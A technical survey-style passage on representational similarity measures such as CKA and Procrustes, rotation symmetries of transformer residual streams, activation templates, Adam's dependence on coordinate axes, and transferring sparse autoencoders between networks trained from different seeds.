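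In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits in the normal way, and another 20 with an extra loss that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy. Similarity between the specialised and normal networks was 0.976 on CKA, 0.961 on RSA and 0.941 on Procrustes, which was not statistically different from the similarity among the normal networks. But the specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred images, averaging 28.2% against 31.8%, and relied on more class-specific pathways. Measures that ignore rotation can be expected to miss some of these differences, because how neurons divide up the work depends on the choice of axes. The difference on blurred images is more worrying, although it is small and only just statistically significant.

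### Changing CKA without changing what a network does

A low score can mislead too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when someone takes a copy of a representation and moves one group of inputs further and further from the rest. Let ρ be the smaller group's share of the inputs. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the copy and the original approaches

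ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the smaller group's mean / average squared length of all activations) × √PR

Here PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if one direction holds all the variance, and it equals the number of directions if they share the variance equally. The limit doesn't depend on the direction of the move. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and one typical input moved far away, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved. This is again due to the weighting by variance, since the gap between the moved input and the rest eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy.

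Davari and colleagues then tested this on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and moved those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of only one image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances.

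They also trained the network to change its own CKA scores. One part of the training objective kept the outputs close to the original network's, and the other pushed the table of CKA scores between layers towards a chosen pattern. The original accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.5% after they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as dissimilar as possible. The researchers also produced tables of scores that looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%. In the network whose layers they had made similar, training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else. Their theorem describes this same change, although the objective did not specify it.

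The experiment compared layers of one network, and the changes were deliberate. Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they say that many of the problematic transformations may not arise in ordinary use. The experiment is a stronger warning to anyone who trains a network to reach a high CKA score, because optimisation can find easy ways to raise it.

Irrelevant variation can also make a similarity score low when two networks do share a signal. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), if two networks contain the same k-dimensional signal but one also has strong noise in many other directions, their linear CKA over P inputs cannot be much higher than √(k/P). This limit is about 0.1 for a ten-dimensional signal and 1,000 inputs.

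### What a high score does guarantee

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that two representations with near-perfect linear CKA must be close, in the sense that their Procrustes error is low after the best choice of scale.

Let c be the CKA score. We first rescale one network so that the two tables of dot products, K and L, have the same overall size. Since c is the cosine between them, ‖L − K‖² = 2‖L‖²(1 − c). A standard matrix inequality bounds the squared Procrustes error by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of L − K. That sum is at most √r × ‖L − K‖, where r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Dividing by the target network's total variance gives

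share of variance unexplained ≤ √(2r(1 − c)/PR)

where PR is the target's participation ratio. The same limit applies to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, as long as the penalty is weak enough not to spoil the fit. The best rotation and scaling is one of the maps that such a regression could choose, so the regression can only do as well or better.

In the two-feature example, with the original layer as the target, the bound allows 1.4% of the variance to go unexplained. The deleted feature accounts for 1.0%, so the whole feature can be missing without violating the bound.

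In wide layers the bound is much looser. For two layers with 1,280 coordinates, r can be as high as 2,560. If the target's participation ratio is 10, CKA must exceed 0.998 before the bound rules out a complete failure to explain the target, and about 0.999995 before it guarantees that a rotation and scaling explain 95% of the variance. These are worst cases, and real networks may do far better at the same score. Yamins and Nayebi also give a sharper bound, in which the unexplained share shrinks in proportion to 1 − c, but it requires a fixed number of dimensions whose variances all stay well above zero. This excludes the nearly vanishing features at issue here.

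Good ridge prediction, however, does not guarantee a high CKA score. Suppose network A has M copies of one feature and a single copy of another, while network B has one copy of the first and M copies of the second. If each feature's outgoing weights are divided among its copies, both networks compute the same function, and linear regression predicts each network's activations perfectly from the other's. But for uncorrelated features of equal size, linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is about 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Procrustes similarity falls more slowly, to 0.57 for ten copies. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that two networks encode different things.

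*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* describes a similar one-way relation between Procrustes distance and linear readouts. If the suitably normalised Procrustes distance is small, the two networks' readouts differ little on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two tables of dot products is concentrated in a few directions. When many small directions differ, the readouts can agree well on average while the Procrustes distance stays large. For example, the layer with a hundred missing features has a CKA of 0.995 but a Procrustes similarity of 0.707.

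### The case for the measures

That paper also gives the best reason to take CKA seriously. Suppose we train a linear readout on each network to predict a target z, which has one number per input, and penalise large weights. The two readouts are proportional to Kz and Lz, so their agreement is zᵀKLz. Averaging this over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs gives Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of linear CKA. The score is therefore a normalised average of how well two networks agree across many possible tasks, which is useful when we don't know in advance which tasks will matter.

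However, an average can hide the loss of a rare or small feature. In the two-feature layer, the penalty makes the readout of the main feature 100 times as strong as that of the small one, and agreement on the main feature counts 10,000 times as much. Replacing the penalty on the weights with one on the strength of the readout turns the score into CCA, which treats both features equally. Deleting the small feature then gives canonical correlations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. But CCA also gives the same weight to a direction that contains only noise.

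The paper also defines a worst-case score, the lowest agreement on any target. Centring makes both readouts zero for a target that is the same for every input, so this score is never above 0 and can't serve as a general safeguard. A researcher has to restrict it to targets worth preserving, and the paper suggests fixed sets of targets as a direction for future work.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) defend the measures on different grounds. Usable information is how much a representation can improve the predictions of a chosen family of predictors. They call two representations similar if each can reconstruct the other using maps from that family, and the score is the share of variance explained by the worse reconstruction. They prove that if both reconstructions are perfect, and combining two maps always gives another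 in the family, the two representations are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input.

They also tested stitching across 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching feeds one network's activations through a fitted map into the remaining layers of another. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability that the stitched network kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also stitched well, so a high score was sufficient for shared function but not necessary. In the fully connected networks, CKA and RSA tracked the reconstruction score closely when the maps were rotations with scaling (R² of 0.937 and 0.912). All the models were supervised image classifiers, and none was a transformer.

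A nearly perfect reconstruction, unlike a perfect one, can omit a rare feature. Deleting the rare feature in the table still leaves a reconstruction score of 0.999. The loss would probably not show up in the accuracy test either, because a feature that is present on one input in 1,000 and matters only there can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The stitching results are good evidence that similar networks share what they need for their main task. They provide little evidence about a feature that seldom affects that task, which matters if someone wants to hold the feature in place with a template (an arrangement of activations that another network has to match). A feature that marks an unusual but dangerous request could be of this kind.

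### Checks for small and rare features

The simplest remedy is to change the inputs. If half the test inputs contain the rare feature instead of one in 1,000, its variance rises from 0.1 to 25. Deleting the feature then lowers linear CKA to 0.970 and Procrustes similarity to 0.894. Yamins and Nayebi note that a biased choice of inputs gives the score for a different distribution of inputs. That is normally a flaw, but here it is intended, and it is acceptable as long as researchers report this score separately from the one on ordinary inputs.

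Probes for named features are more direct. In the BERT experiment, the sentiment probe lost most of its advantage over chance before CKA showed a detectable difference. Bertram and colleagues found something similar when they compared different samples of neurons from mouse visual cortex. Correlation-based scores stayed near their maximum, while the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell in one case from 0.80 to 0.20. A probe needs balanced test inputs, because always answering "absent" would be 99.9% accurate for the rare feature. Fitting a new probe to each network can show that both contain the feature, but not that it lies along the same direction in both.

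Regression can locate a loss if researchers report explained variance separately for each direction. In the two-feature layer, the pooled figure of 99.0% combines 100% for one feature and 0% for the other. Researchers also have to run the regression both ways, because the original layer predicts the damaged one perfectly despite the loss.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures together. Ding and colleagues' benchmarks support this, since no measure was best throughout. When the language models differed in seed and layer, CKA tracked probe accuracy slightly better than Procrustes, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks against 0.86 and 0.89. When the models differed in seed and deleted components, Procrustes did better, at 0.86 against CKA's 0.75. A large gap between the two measures, like the one between 0.995 and 0.707, suggests that many small directions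 differ.

Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models with various seeds and tested them on unusual sentences, such as ones that depend on antonyms or numbers. The models' accuracy varied, but no similarity measure in the study had a rank correlation above 0.25 with those differences. Researchers who want a template to preserve behaviour on unusual inputs therefore have to test that behaviour directly.

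## What does a fixed template require of a network?

A template gives each input a target point in d-dimensional space. An input can also be a concept, such as dogs, whose point might be the average activation over many sentences about dogs. Researchers can record the points from an existing network or design them by hand, for instance by placing the seven days of the week on a circle. For n inputs, the template is a table T with n rows and d columns. Let H be the matrix of activations for the same inputs at a chosen layer of the network that has to match the template.

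Training with a template adds a penalty for the mismatch between H and T to the ordinary training loss. How much this constrains the network depends on how the penalty measures mismatch.

### Four ways to demand a match

The strictest penalty is the pointwise error, ‖H − T‖². It is zero only if H and T are equal in every entry, so it is the only one of the four penalties that requires coordinate-level equivalence. This requirement applies only to the template's inputs, so the network can still place other inputs elsewhere.

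A second option is to fit an affine map from the activations to the template and penalise only the remaining error:

min ‖HA + 1bᵀ − T‖², over all matrices A and vectors b

Here 1 is a column of ones, so b shifts every row by the same amount. If H and T have the same width and the centred template has full rank, the penalty is zero exactly when H is an affine transformation of T. The network can then stretch the template arbitrarily or store it at a thousandth of its original size, because A can undo either change. The penalty therefore requires only that a linear readout can recover the template. With d + 1 inputs or fewer, it usually requires nothing, for the same reason that CCA can't distinguish between very wide layers.

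The direction of the fit also matters. If the map runs from the template to the activations, a network that gives every input the same activation vector has zero error, with A = 0. Penalizing this error therefore rewards a network for discarding the template.

The third option is a relational constraint that compares tables of dot products, using the penalty ‖HHᵀ − TTᵀ‖². As with a perfect linear CKA score, equal tables mean that H = TQ for some rotation or reflection Q. If the researcher also centres both matrices and divides each table by its norm, the shift and scale of H are also left free.

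Finally, a researcher can require only that each input has the same k nearest neighbours in H as in T. Apart from ties, this requirement is a set of strict inequalities between distances, so every coordinate of every input can move a little without violating it. Neighbour lists change abruptly, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for this constraint.

The table counts the numbers that each constraint leaves open, for templates of full rank with more than d + 1 inputs.

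| Constraint | Satisfied exactly when | Free numbers at width 512 | Free numbers at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise error | H = T | 0 | 0 |
| Dot products | H = TQ | 130,816 | 8,386,560 |
| Dot products, centred and scaled | H = aTQ plus a shift | 131,329 | 8,390,657 |
| Error after a learned affine map | H = TA plus a shift, with A invertible | 262,656 | 16,781,312 |
| Neighbours | Each input keeps its k nearest neighbours | Every entry of H, within limits | Every entry of H, within limits |

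The figures in the second row come from counting the conditions on Q. A d × d matrix has d² entries. Requiring each column to have length 1 removes d degrees of freedom, and requiring every pair of columns to be perpendicular removes another d(d − 1)/2. That leaves d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is one angle in two dimensions and three angles in three. A score that ignores rotation gives no information about these angles, even when it is perfect.

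Matching a few points fixes only a small part of the rotation. If the template's points span r dimensions in a network of width d, a pointwise match leaves (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 of the numbers that define the rotation free. Ten centred concept points span at most nine dimensions, so at width 4,096 a perfect match fixes at most 36,819 numbers and leaves at least 8,349,741 free. A steering vector within the dimensions the points span would mean the same thing in both networks' coordinates, but the match doesn't guarantee this for a vector outside them.

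### What has to be specified for reuse

Researchers usually match a template to make another tool work, such as a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. This requires several choices that a similarity score does not record.

The researcher has to specify the inputs, the layer and, in a transformer, the token position. The researcher also has to fix the coordinates, and the rule for converting between them depends on what is being carried over. Suppose the new network's activations are xA wherever the old network's were x, for some invertible matrix A. A steering vector v becomes vA. A probe computes x·w, so its weights have to become A⁻¹w to give the same answer. If A doubles one coordinate, a steering vector along it has to double, while a probe's weight on it has to halve. For a rotation, the two rules give the same direction. A sparse autoencoder needs the probe rule for its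 encoder, which reads activations, and the steering rule for its decoder, which reconstructs them.

Small mistakes in the coordinates can ruin the result. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* describes a test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which the new coordinates were the old ones reordered, with some signs flipped. The test transferred a LoRA adapter, a small trained addition to the weights, which classified the sentiment of sentences with an accuracy of 0.945. With the correct map, the adapter scored 0.944 in the new coordinates. With the right order but without the sign flips, it scored 0.523, about the same as the model without an adapter.

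The scale of a network's activations determines how strongly a fixed steering vector affects it. If the activations are ten times larger, the same vector has about a tenth of the relative effect. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that a transformer with RMSNorm can multiply its whole residual stream by any positive number without changing its function. Every layer's output must be multiplied by the same number, so that the additions stay in proportion. A template that fixes the scale at one layer therefore indirectly fixes it at the others, because if only that layer's activations grew tenfold, everything the later layers added would count for a tenth as much.

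Linear CKA and Procrustes distance normally don't detect the offset because they are computed on centred activations. Adding a constant vector to the stream changes the length and direction of each token's vector by a different amount, and after RMSNorm no fixed correction to the next weights can undo that. So even a perfect score on centred activations doesn't show that the later layers of two networks receive equivalent inputs.

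The later weights matter as well. Two networks could have identical activations at layer 6 but different weights from layer 7 onwards, so that one uses a feature and the other does not. A probe for that feature would work in both networks, since it reads only the activations, but a steering vector might work in only one.

### Why a new network can adopt any rotation

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models, prove that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function after a rotation of its residual stream. Let X be the stream, Q the rotation and W_in and W_out the matrices with which a layer reads from and writes to the stream. The proof follows the numbers through the network:

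1. Multiplying the embedding matrix by Q makes the stream start at XQ instead of X.
2. Because Q does not change the size of any vector, RMSNorm(XQ) = RMSNorm(X)Q.
3. Each W_in becomes QᵀW_in. The product QQᵀ cancels, and the attention heads and MLP neurons (MLPs are the layers between the attention layers) receive exactly the same numbers as before.
4. Each W_out becomes W_out Q. If the layer used to add Z to the stream, it now adds ZQ, and the sum is (X + Z)Q.
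5. The final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, also gets a factor of Qᵀ, and the predictions are unchanged.

Suppose a network satisfies the dot-product constraint and reaches a training loss of L. Its activations are TQ for some Q. Rotating its weights by Qᵀ gives a network whose activations are exactly the template T and whose loss is still L. So for a network trained from scratch, the best possible loss is the same whether we fix the exact coordinates of the activations (the pointwise constraint) or only their shape (the dot-product constraint).

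The template's shape can itself hurt performance on the task. If a template puts two inputs in the same place but the task requires different answers for them, rotating the template won't separate them. The argument also assumes that the template and the network have the same width, though Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show that a function can carry over to a wider stream.

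All the layers must also share one rotation. Templates for layers 4 and 8 that come from the same source network can be rotated together. If they come from two unrelated networks, matching both may require two different rotations, but the residual stream allows only one. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes an extended architecture that adds a rotation to every skip connection, the path along which the stream bypasses a layer, so that each block can have its own.

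In their work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. In one model, all the layers used the same rotation, and in another, each read and each write had its own. After slight differences early in training, both models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one. The model with a single rotation is mathematically the ordinary model with a rotated stream, so its result mainly rules out numerical problems. The other result is more informative because it shows that layers can learn to work together even when their weights use unrelated coordinate systems.

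### Why a trained network is different

A trained network already has its own coordinate system. Suppose its activations are TQ, a perfect copy of the template T under an unknown random rotation Q. In a wide layer, the pointwise error ‖TQ − T‖² is then about 2‖T‖². This penalty is about twice as large as the penalty for a network whose activations are all zero, which is ‖T‖², even though the rotated copy has exactly the template's geometry.

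Training may reduce such a penalty most easily by making the activations very small. A transformer with RMSNorm can shrink its whole residual stream without changing its function, and this could remove up to half the error without bringing the shape any closer to the template's coordinates.

If the researcher knows Q, there are two exact solutions. The researcher can multiply Qᵀ into the network's weights, which makes its activations equal T, or leave the network unchanged and replace the template with TQ. Replacing the template is usually simpler because everything else that depends on the network's coordinates still works.

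Without Q, training could in principle still rotate the network's representation to fit the template. It can build up a rotation in tiny steps, and the network computes the same function at every step if all the matrices that read from or write to the stream rotate together. (Training cannot produce a reflection this way.) But a penalty at one layer doesn't directly rotate the later matrices. They adjust only because the ordinary loss rises when they no longer match the rotated stream.

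Even when two settings of a network's weights compute the same function, the loss can rise sharply along the straight line between them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport* tested this with two copies of a 1.1-billion-parameter model that computed the same function but differed in the order and signs of their coordinates. Moving in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's raised the loss by as much as 6.36. Aligning the order and signs first eliminated the rise. Gradient descent need not follow a straight line, so this doesn't prove that a pointwise penalty would do the same damage.

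Freezing the later layers makes the problem worse. They were trained to compute RMSNorm(H)W, but if the earlier layers learn to produce HQ instead of H, the frozen layers compute RMSNorm(H)QW. For a random Q, each direction they read from H is then nearly perpendicular to the one they were trained to read.

Knowing that two networks compute the same function doesn't help to find Q, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves. If a rule used only the networks' functions to work out the map between them, it would return the same map after someone rotated the second network, because the rotation doesn't change that network's function. But the rotation does change the correct map, so any method of finding Q needs activations or weights. Q can't simply be guessed either, because *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that the rotations between separately trained networks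 look random.

Networks with a common ancestor are an exception. In the signed-permutation study, when coordinates were matched between language models and versions of them trained further, 96.2% to 100% kept their place and sign. The best starting assumption for such a pair is that no map is needed. But the activations can still differ when the coordinates are shared. When a sparse autoencoder trained on one general-purpose model was applied directly to its mathematics-trained descendant, the squared error was 67% of the variation in the activations.

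### What breaks the symmetry

The proof in *SliceGPT* assumes a plain RMSNorm, but some transformers use LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A rotated template may place part of a feature along that direction, where later layers can't read it.

On its own, this restricts the rotation very little. The rotations that leave one direction in place still have (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free numbers, or 8,382,465 at width 4,096, which is only 4,095 fewer than without the restriction. At that width, a random rotation puts on average 1/4,096 of a feature's squared length along the lost direction. Ashkboos and colleagues also show how to remove the restriction by building the subtraction of the mean into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream, which turns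 LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the network's output.

The learned gains of the normalisation layers are a much tighter restriction if they stay in place. Most versions of RMSNorm divide a vector by its size, then multiply each coordinate by its own gain. Suppose a two-coordinate network has gains of 1 and 2, and we rotate its stream by 45 degrees. To compute the same function, the rotated network must multiply its normalised vectors by the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Gains can't do this because they act on each coordinate separately. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only changes still allowed are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. The signed-permutation study checked five public language models and found no two coordinates with the same gains throughout any of them.

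But multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weights, which leaves every gain equal to 1, removes the restriction. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language models so that they can run at 4-bit precision, does this before rotating. A network trained from scratch can also learn weights for which all the gains are 1, so gains normally don't stop it from adopting a rotated template. One exception is a network that uses the same matrix for its embedding and its final predictions, because multiplying the last set of gains into that matrix would also change the embedding.

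Leaving both LayerNorm and the gains in place narrows the permitted changes further, to reordering the coordinates and flipping all the signs at once. In the same study, flipping signs independently in GPT-2, an older model with LayerNorm, changed its output scores by 105.8. Permitted changes to seven other models shifted the scores by at most about 0.0001.

### Adam's preferred axes

For each weight, the Adam optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, this makes every weight move by about the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves the weights along (1, 1), whereas gradient descent moves them along (0.6, 0.8). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The rotation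 changes Adam's step but not gradient descent's.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam's path, but rotating them generally does. Singh tested this inside attention heads, where the query and key weights (the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which) can be rotated together without changing the attention scores. Two copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations diverged at Adam's first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56% of their size. With gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent apart from numerical noise.

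Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes extreme coordinates, and two later experiments comparing it with other optimisers largely confirm this. Both used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If a network has no preferred axes, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The kurtosis was more than 100 above this baseline with Adam, but stayed close to it when they used gradient descent with momentum. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a kurtosis of 140 for GPT-2 models trained with Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. The extreme values also persisted in models whose normalisation had one gain for all coordinates, so separate gains are not needed to produce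 them. These models are small by current standards, but the differences between optimisers are very large.

Guda uses "privileged" in another sense, to describe the geometry around the direction of the token that a model predicts. That geometry would rotate with the rest of the network, so it does not favour any coordinates.

For any rotation of the template, there is a network that fits it and works just as well, but Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes, so it may take longer to find that network or may find a worse one. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. This seems to conflict with Elhage and colleagues, who trained a network with a separate rotation for every layer and found no harm. A likely explanation is that they rotated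 only the side of each matrix that connects to the residual stream, while a rotation of the parameter space can also mix weights that belong to different neurons. If so, Adam should do only slightly worse with a rotated template, though neither experiment trained a network on a template. Optimisers whose steps rotate with the weights, such as gradient descent and Muon, avoid the problem in principle.

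Changing a trained network's coordinates can also affect later training. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) edited a 123.8-million-parameter transformer partway through training by multiplying some matrices by a constant and dividing their partners by the same constant. The loss hardly changed at first, but after further training, the edited model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 3.78 higher than an unedited model's. Periodically rebalancing the matrices reduced the gap to within 0.02. Rotating a network, rather than rescaling it as Kim did, causes a similar difficulty for Adam. Adam stores a running average of squared gradients for each weight, but rotating these averages exactly would require products of different weights' gradients, which it doesn't store. So a researcher who rotates a trained network into a template's coordinates and then continues with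 Adam can't expect training to follow the same course.

### Inside the layers

The residual stream can be rotated freely because every layer first multiplies it by a matrix, which can absorb the rotation. Inside an MLP, a fixed function φ limits which rotations are possible. The MLP multiplies its input by a first matrix to get a vector z, applies φ to each entry of z separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Rotating the neurons' activations by R would mean including R in the first matrix, before φ is applied, which works only if φ(zR) = φ(z)R.

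A small example shows why this fails. Let φ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let z = (1, −1). Then φ(z) = (1, 0), and rotating this clockwise by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, −0.71). Rotating z first gives about (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No choice of weights could produce (0.71, −0.71), because ReLU never outputs a negative number. A rotated template for ReLU neurons can therefore be impossible to match. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), one can still rotate the activations after φ and undo the rotation in the second matrix, but the weights can't fully absorb the rotation. The network would have to perform it as an extra step.

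Reordering the neurons always works, because φ is the same function for every neuron. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states this for any MLP whose φ acts on one number at a time. Many current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply one set of neurons by a second set, the gates, so the two sets have to be reordered together.

Whether rescaling works depends on φ. Doubling the input to a ReLU neuron doubles its output, so halving the neuron's outgoing weights restores the original function. As Kim notes, this fails for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because doubling its input doesn't exactly double its output. In a gated MLP, the neurons that are not gates enter the product linearly, so, as Li and Shen point out, each can be multiplied by any nonzero number, including a negative one, if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. An MLP with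 16,384 ReLU neurons has 16,384 free scales and a choice of order, whereas a rotation in 16,384 dimensions has 134,209,536 free parameters.

Attention heads are more flexible than the stream or the MLP. A head takes a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. That matrix can undo any invertible linear map of the values, so the distances between value vectors have no fixed meaning. The queries and keys have a similar freedom, but many models encode word order by rotating pairs of their coordinates. *GaugeQuant* shows that only rotations within those same pairs are then compatible with the encoding.

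| Where the template applies | Changes that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Any rotation or reflection, and one scale for all layers |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains kept | Reordering, separate sign flips, and one scale for all layers |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains kept | Reordering, one sign flip for all coordinates, and one scale for all layers |
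| Values in an attention head | Any invertible linear map |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and a positive scale for each neuron |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering |
| Non-gate neurons in a gated MLP | Reordering together with the gates, and any non-zero scale for each neuron |

A dot-product constraint suits the residual stream because it allows any rotation of the template, and the weights can absorb these rotations. It is too loose for ReLU neurons, where the weights generally can't absorb a rotation. It is also too strict, because it penalises a network for doubling one neuron's activations and halving its outgoing weights, which doesn't change what the network computes.

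## How far apart are networks that differ only in their random seed?

Reusing a geometry is easiest between two networks with the same architecture and training data. If a template from one doesn't fit the other without correction, it is unlikely to fit a network with different data or a different size. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by independent researcher Jordan McCann, tests this most directly, comparing networks of two kinds.

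The first kind is a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters and 64 coordinates in its residual stream. It reads strings of three types of bracket and predicts, at every position, the current bracket, how many brackets are still open and whether the string is valid so far. McCann trained one such network, copied its input and output weights into four others, froze those weights, and trained the rest from different seeds. Five more networks shared no weights. The second kind is Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers, 512 coordinates and about 70 million parameters. van der Wal and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra seeds of it to study the stability of training. Their seeds also change the order of the training data, as *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) points out.

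### One network's autoencoder on another's activations

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed's residual stream, with eight dictionary directions per coordinate, and gave it another seed's activations for the same inputs. If the two seeds shared a coordinate system, the autoencoder would reconstruct both sets of activations about equally well. McCann then used Procrustes to fit one rotation from the second network's centred activations to the first's, applied it, and ran the unchanged autoencoder on the result.

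Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is. The firing correlation is calculated separately for each dictionary direction. It is the correlation, across tokens, between the weight the encoder gives that direction on the first network's activations and the weight it gives it on the second's. The table gives the range across sites, the points in the stream where McCann recorded activations.

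| Networks | Score | Without rotation | After one fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | Explained variance | Negative at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy, nothing shared | Explained variance | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Toy, shared input and output weights | Mean firing correlation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
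| Pythia-70m | Mean firing correlation | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Pythia-70m | Features with a firing correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

In Pythia, the unrotated scores are negative from the third layer's output onwards. In the toy setting, a larger autoencoder with 32 directions per coordinate scored as low as −6.56.

A reconstruction with the right mean and variance but no relation to the activations would score −1, so a score of −2.11 means that the output is also too large or off-centre. Networks with different seeds can differ in their mean activation, and an autoencoder's decoder bias adds back the mean of the network it was trained on. Since McCann fitted the rotation to centred activations, the correction may repair an offset as well as a rotation. McCann reports no control that corrects only the mean, which would separate the two effects. In either case, the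 dictionary is unusable on the second network without the correction.

### How random is the rotation?

McCann measured how far each fitted rotation R is from the identity, ‖R − I‖. The square of this distance is 2d − 2 tr(R), where the trace tr(R) is the sum of the cosines between each coordinate axis and its rotated image. In a random rotation these cosines nearly cancel, so the distance is about √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia's 512 coordinates. The average over 56 fits (eight pairs of networks at seven sites) was 31.99.

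This test is sensitive to directions that stay in place. If R had fixed just ten of the 512 directions and turned the others at random, the distance would have been about 31.7, whereas the middle 80% of the fits lay between 31.94 and 32.03. R is not close to a reordering of the coordinates either. The nearest reordering was 29.6 away, about the same as the best match found for a random matrix. Any bias Adam has toward particular axes therefore doesn't give separate Pythia runs a common coordinate system, even up to relabelling, except perhaps for a handful of coordinates.

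McCann also compared the angles through which R turns the space with those of random rotations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no difference (p = 1.000), but this is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The test assumes independent angles, whereas the angles of a random rotation repel one another and end up almost evenly spaced, which pushes the p-value towards 1. Many non-random matrices would also pass. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along has perfectly evenly spaced angles.

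A more basic problem is that two networks with nothing in common would also produce a random-looking R, so R's randomness is not evidence of a shared geometry. The Procrustes formula, R = UVᵀ, discards the singular values, so a direction with a millionth of the variance affects R's distance from the identity as much as the direction with the most variance. In directions where the networks share no signal, the fit matches noise to noise. Evidence of a shared geometry has to come from how well the activations match after the rotation.

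In one of McCann's toy runs, for example, the rotation fitted between two checkpoints at the input embedding was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 of a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Yet the autoencoder transferred between the checkpoints with an explained variance of at least 0.90 and no rotation at all. These results are compatible because, by the formula, a distance of 10.4 gives a trace of about 10. Roughly ten directions stayed where they were, and the other 54 could point anywhere. The toy's inputs use nine tokens and six position coordinates, so after centring the embeddings vary in at most 14 directions, and the data don't determine the rotation in the remaining 50.

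Fitting noise can't be the whole explanation in Pythia, because ten fixed directions would have shown up in the distance and the raw transfer fails. The leading directions seem to differ between seeds. It isn't known how many of the 512 directions the fit determines, but one could find out by splitting the inputs in half, fitting a rotation to each half and counting the directions on which the two rotations agree.

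### A stricter test than reconstruction

An autoencoder processes one activation vector at a time. The explained variance would therefore stay the same if the second network's activations were shuffled so that every vector was matched to the wrong sentence. A high score after rotation shows that the autoencoder can reconstruct the rotated activations well, but not that the two networks put the same input in the same place.

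As a baseline in the toy experiment, McCann gave the autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The autoencoder explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations of a sibling network. Nearly all of the recovery could therefore come from matching the covariance. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia, so the figure of 0.85 to 0.99 is hard to interpret.

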